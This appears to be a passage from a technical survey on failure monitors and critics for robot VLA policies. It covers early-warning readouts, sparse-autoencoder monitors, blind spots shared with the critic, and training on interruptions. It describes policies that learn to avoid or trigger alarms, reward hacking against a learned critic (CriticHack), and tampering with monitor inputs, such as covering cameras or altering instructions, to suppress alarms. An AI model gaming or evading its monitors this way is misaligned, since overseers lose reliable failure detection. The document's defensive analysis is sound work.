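Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, show that a score can rank well and still be far from a usable alarm. They covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which reduced its successes on five simulated tasks from 57 to 17 in 100 attempts. They then trained a logistic regression on the policy's internal activations to recognise the last steps before a failure.

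Within failed attempts, this readout ranked the steps with an AUROC of 0.972. But the training and test attempts shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the readout may have recognised familiar situations. Mahato and Ren raise this possibility, and also suggest that the readout may respond to the damaged image or to progress through the task. The damaged image can't fully explain the result, because the rectangle was in every frame of these attempts. Progress through the task is a more worrying explanation, since steps shortly before a failure tend to come late in an attempt.

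When the camera image was shifted sideways instead of covered, the AUROC fell to 0.689 without retraining. The paper also reports no failures in 100 attempts with changed colours, which is hard to reconcile with the 43 failures recorded with the unaltered image.

When the threshold was set so that 5% of readings in unaltered attempts exceeded it, the readout triggered an average of 3.32 warnings per attempt. The previous section described this problem with setting a limit on each reading. Some of those attempts may have been failing, so some warnings may have been correct, but a robot that retreated three times per attempt would have little time left for its task.

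An engineer can test for this shortcut by changing the scene in ways that don't affect how often the policy succeeds. If the alarm rate still rises, the score is responding to the scene.

#### Looking at what moved the score

Ahmed and colleagues offer a more direct check with MIND, a monitor that uses a sparse autoencoder. This network converts the policy's activations into a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Ideally, each number tracks one thing, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper closing next". The team chooses names for these numbers from a fixed list and keeps a name only if it also fits recordings not used to choose it.

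The alarm is a weighted sum of how often these features have been active recently, so it splits exactly into one contribution per feature. Suppose the gripper closes short of a bowl. If "gripper closing next" was active and "gripper near the bowl" was not, MIND reports that the policy decided to close too early. If the largest contribution comes from a feature that is active throughout one task, an engineer has reason to suspect that the alarm is detecting the task rather than a failure.

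With π0.5, the named features ranked failures about as well as the full activations (AUROC 0.991 versus 0.988) and produced half as many false alarms. The names make the alarm easier to inspect but don't prove that it will work elsewhere. Earlier researchers found that most such features in VLAs respond to only a few scenes or episodes, but Ahmed and colleagues argue that this was because of how those researchers built and named the features.

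#### Blind spots shared with the policy

The most dangerous scenes for a monitor are those where the policy and the critic both fail. Suppose 20 of every 100 attempts take place in unfamiliar surroundings, and the policy fails in 15 of those but in only 5 of the other 80. If the critic catches 90% of failures in familiar scenes and 40% in unfamiliar ones, it catches about 10 or 11 of the 20 failures overall. That is just over half, but a test run only in familiar scenes would have shown 90%.

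This is likely when both models learned from the same recordings, and more likely still when the critic takes the policy's features as input. If the policy has mistaken a red cup for the red cube, its features may represent a good grasp of the cube. SAFE's much weaker ranking on new tasks with a real arm fits this pattern.

A critic with broader training may avoid some of these mistakes. In *RoboValue*, a small model called ProcVLM adapted to each task from one demonstration and scored successes above failures in 83% of comparisons. When Liu and colleagues changed the scene's lighting, clutter and appearance, that figure fell to 72%, while Flora's stayed at 90%. An engineer can look for shared blind spots by counting missed failures separately in changed scenes, especially failures that scored as well as a typical success.

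Extra cameras can also help. In tests by Liang and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter version of Robo-Dopamine improved from 0.483 to 0.569 on the measure that weights advances and setbacks equally when it received several views. But extra views won't correct errors in how a model interprets the instruction.

### Training the policy on the monitor's interruptions

So far the policy has stayed fixed. If a team goes on to train it with recordings of interrupted attempts, the critic that guides this training needs a target for the moment of the stop. Let r be the reward at that step, c the penalty for a stop and V(s′) the value of the situation from which the robot resumes. The team can use either of these targets:

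The stop ends the task: y = r − c

The task continues: y = r − c + γ · V(s′)

The choice can reverse what the policy learns. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, each stop incurs a penalty of 1, γ is almost 1, and the monitor stops half of all approaches to the red cube. The approaches it doesn't stop succeed 80% of the time, and after a stop the policy succeeds 60% of the time.

If the stop ends the task, an approach is worth 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.1 on average. Keeping the gripper away from the cube until time runs out is worth 0, so training favours doing nothing. If the task continues after the stop, a stopped approach is worth −1 + 0.6 = −0.4, and approaches are worth 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 on average. The policy then keeps trying to pick up the cube, even though the penalty is the same.

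*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* finds that treating a stop as the end of the task teaches the robot to avoid stops, but task success collapses. In the cube example, the remedy is to carry the value through the stop and end the sum of rewards only when the task ends. If a stop does end the attempt, the target that ends at the stop is correct, and the penalty should match how bad stopping actually is.

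Other rewards can produce the opposite mistake. Suppose the reward is −1 for each reading and a stop carries no penalty. An episode that succeeds at reading 80 then has a return of about −80, while one stopped at reading 10 has a return of about −10. A policy trained this way learns to set off the alarm as soon as possible.

Fewer alarms alone don't show that the policy has improved. If success falls too, the policy is probably avoiding alarms without avoiding errors. The team also needs a measure of success that is independent of the critic, because training can find behaviour that the critic misjudges. Liang and colleagues describe a study named CriticHack in which training a policy against a fixed learned reward could raise both its success rate and the number of times it handled the wrong object. A monitor with the same weakness would have raised no alarm when the policy handled the wrong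 object.

### Tampering with the monitor's inputs

Anyone who can alter the monitor's inputs can cause false stops and missed failures. An altered image could make an attempt that is going well look bad and stop the robot, or it could hide a dropped object. An altered instruction could make the monitor score the robot on the wrong task. If the policy receives the same false instruction, the robot may do the wrong job while the monitor's score stays high.

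Some published tests come close to these cases, although researchers chose the changes to study ordinary weaknesses, not to do as much damage as possible. Liang and colleagues gave models camera views that showed nothing of the task. Most of the models that compared two frames at a time still reported progress, and none of the models had a way to indicate that the view showed too little. Covering a camera might therefore suppress such a monitor's alarm instead of triggering it. Treating a missing view as a separate condition that makes the robot pause would be safer.

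Liu and colleagues kept the video the same and changed the object, action, placement or constraint in the instruction. Every version of Robo-Dopamine gave the true and false instructions exactly the same gain in score in more than half of these comparisons. Flora did best, but it ranked the true instruction above all four altered ones in only 70% of attempts. The survey also mentions RoboRMBench, which tests whether reward models stay consistent when an instruction is reworded without changing its meaning.

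An engineer can make tampering harder by sending the monitor its own copy of the operator's instruction and by comparing images from cameras that don't share a connection. The emergency stop should not depend on those images.
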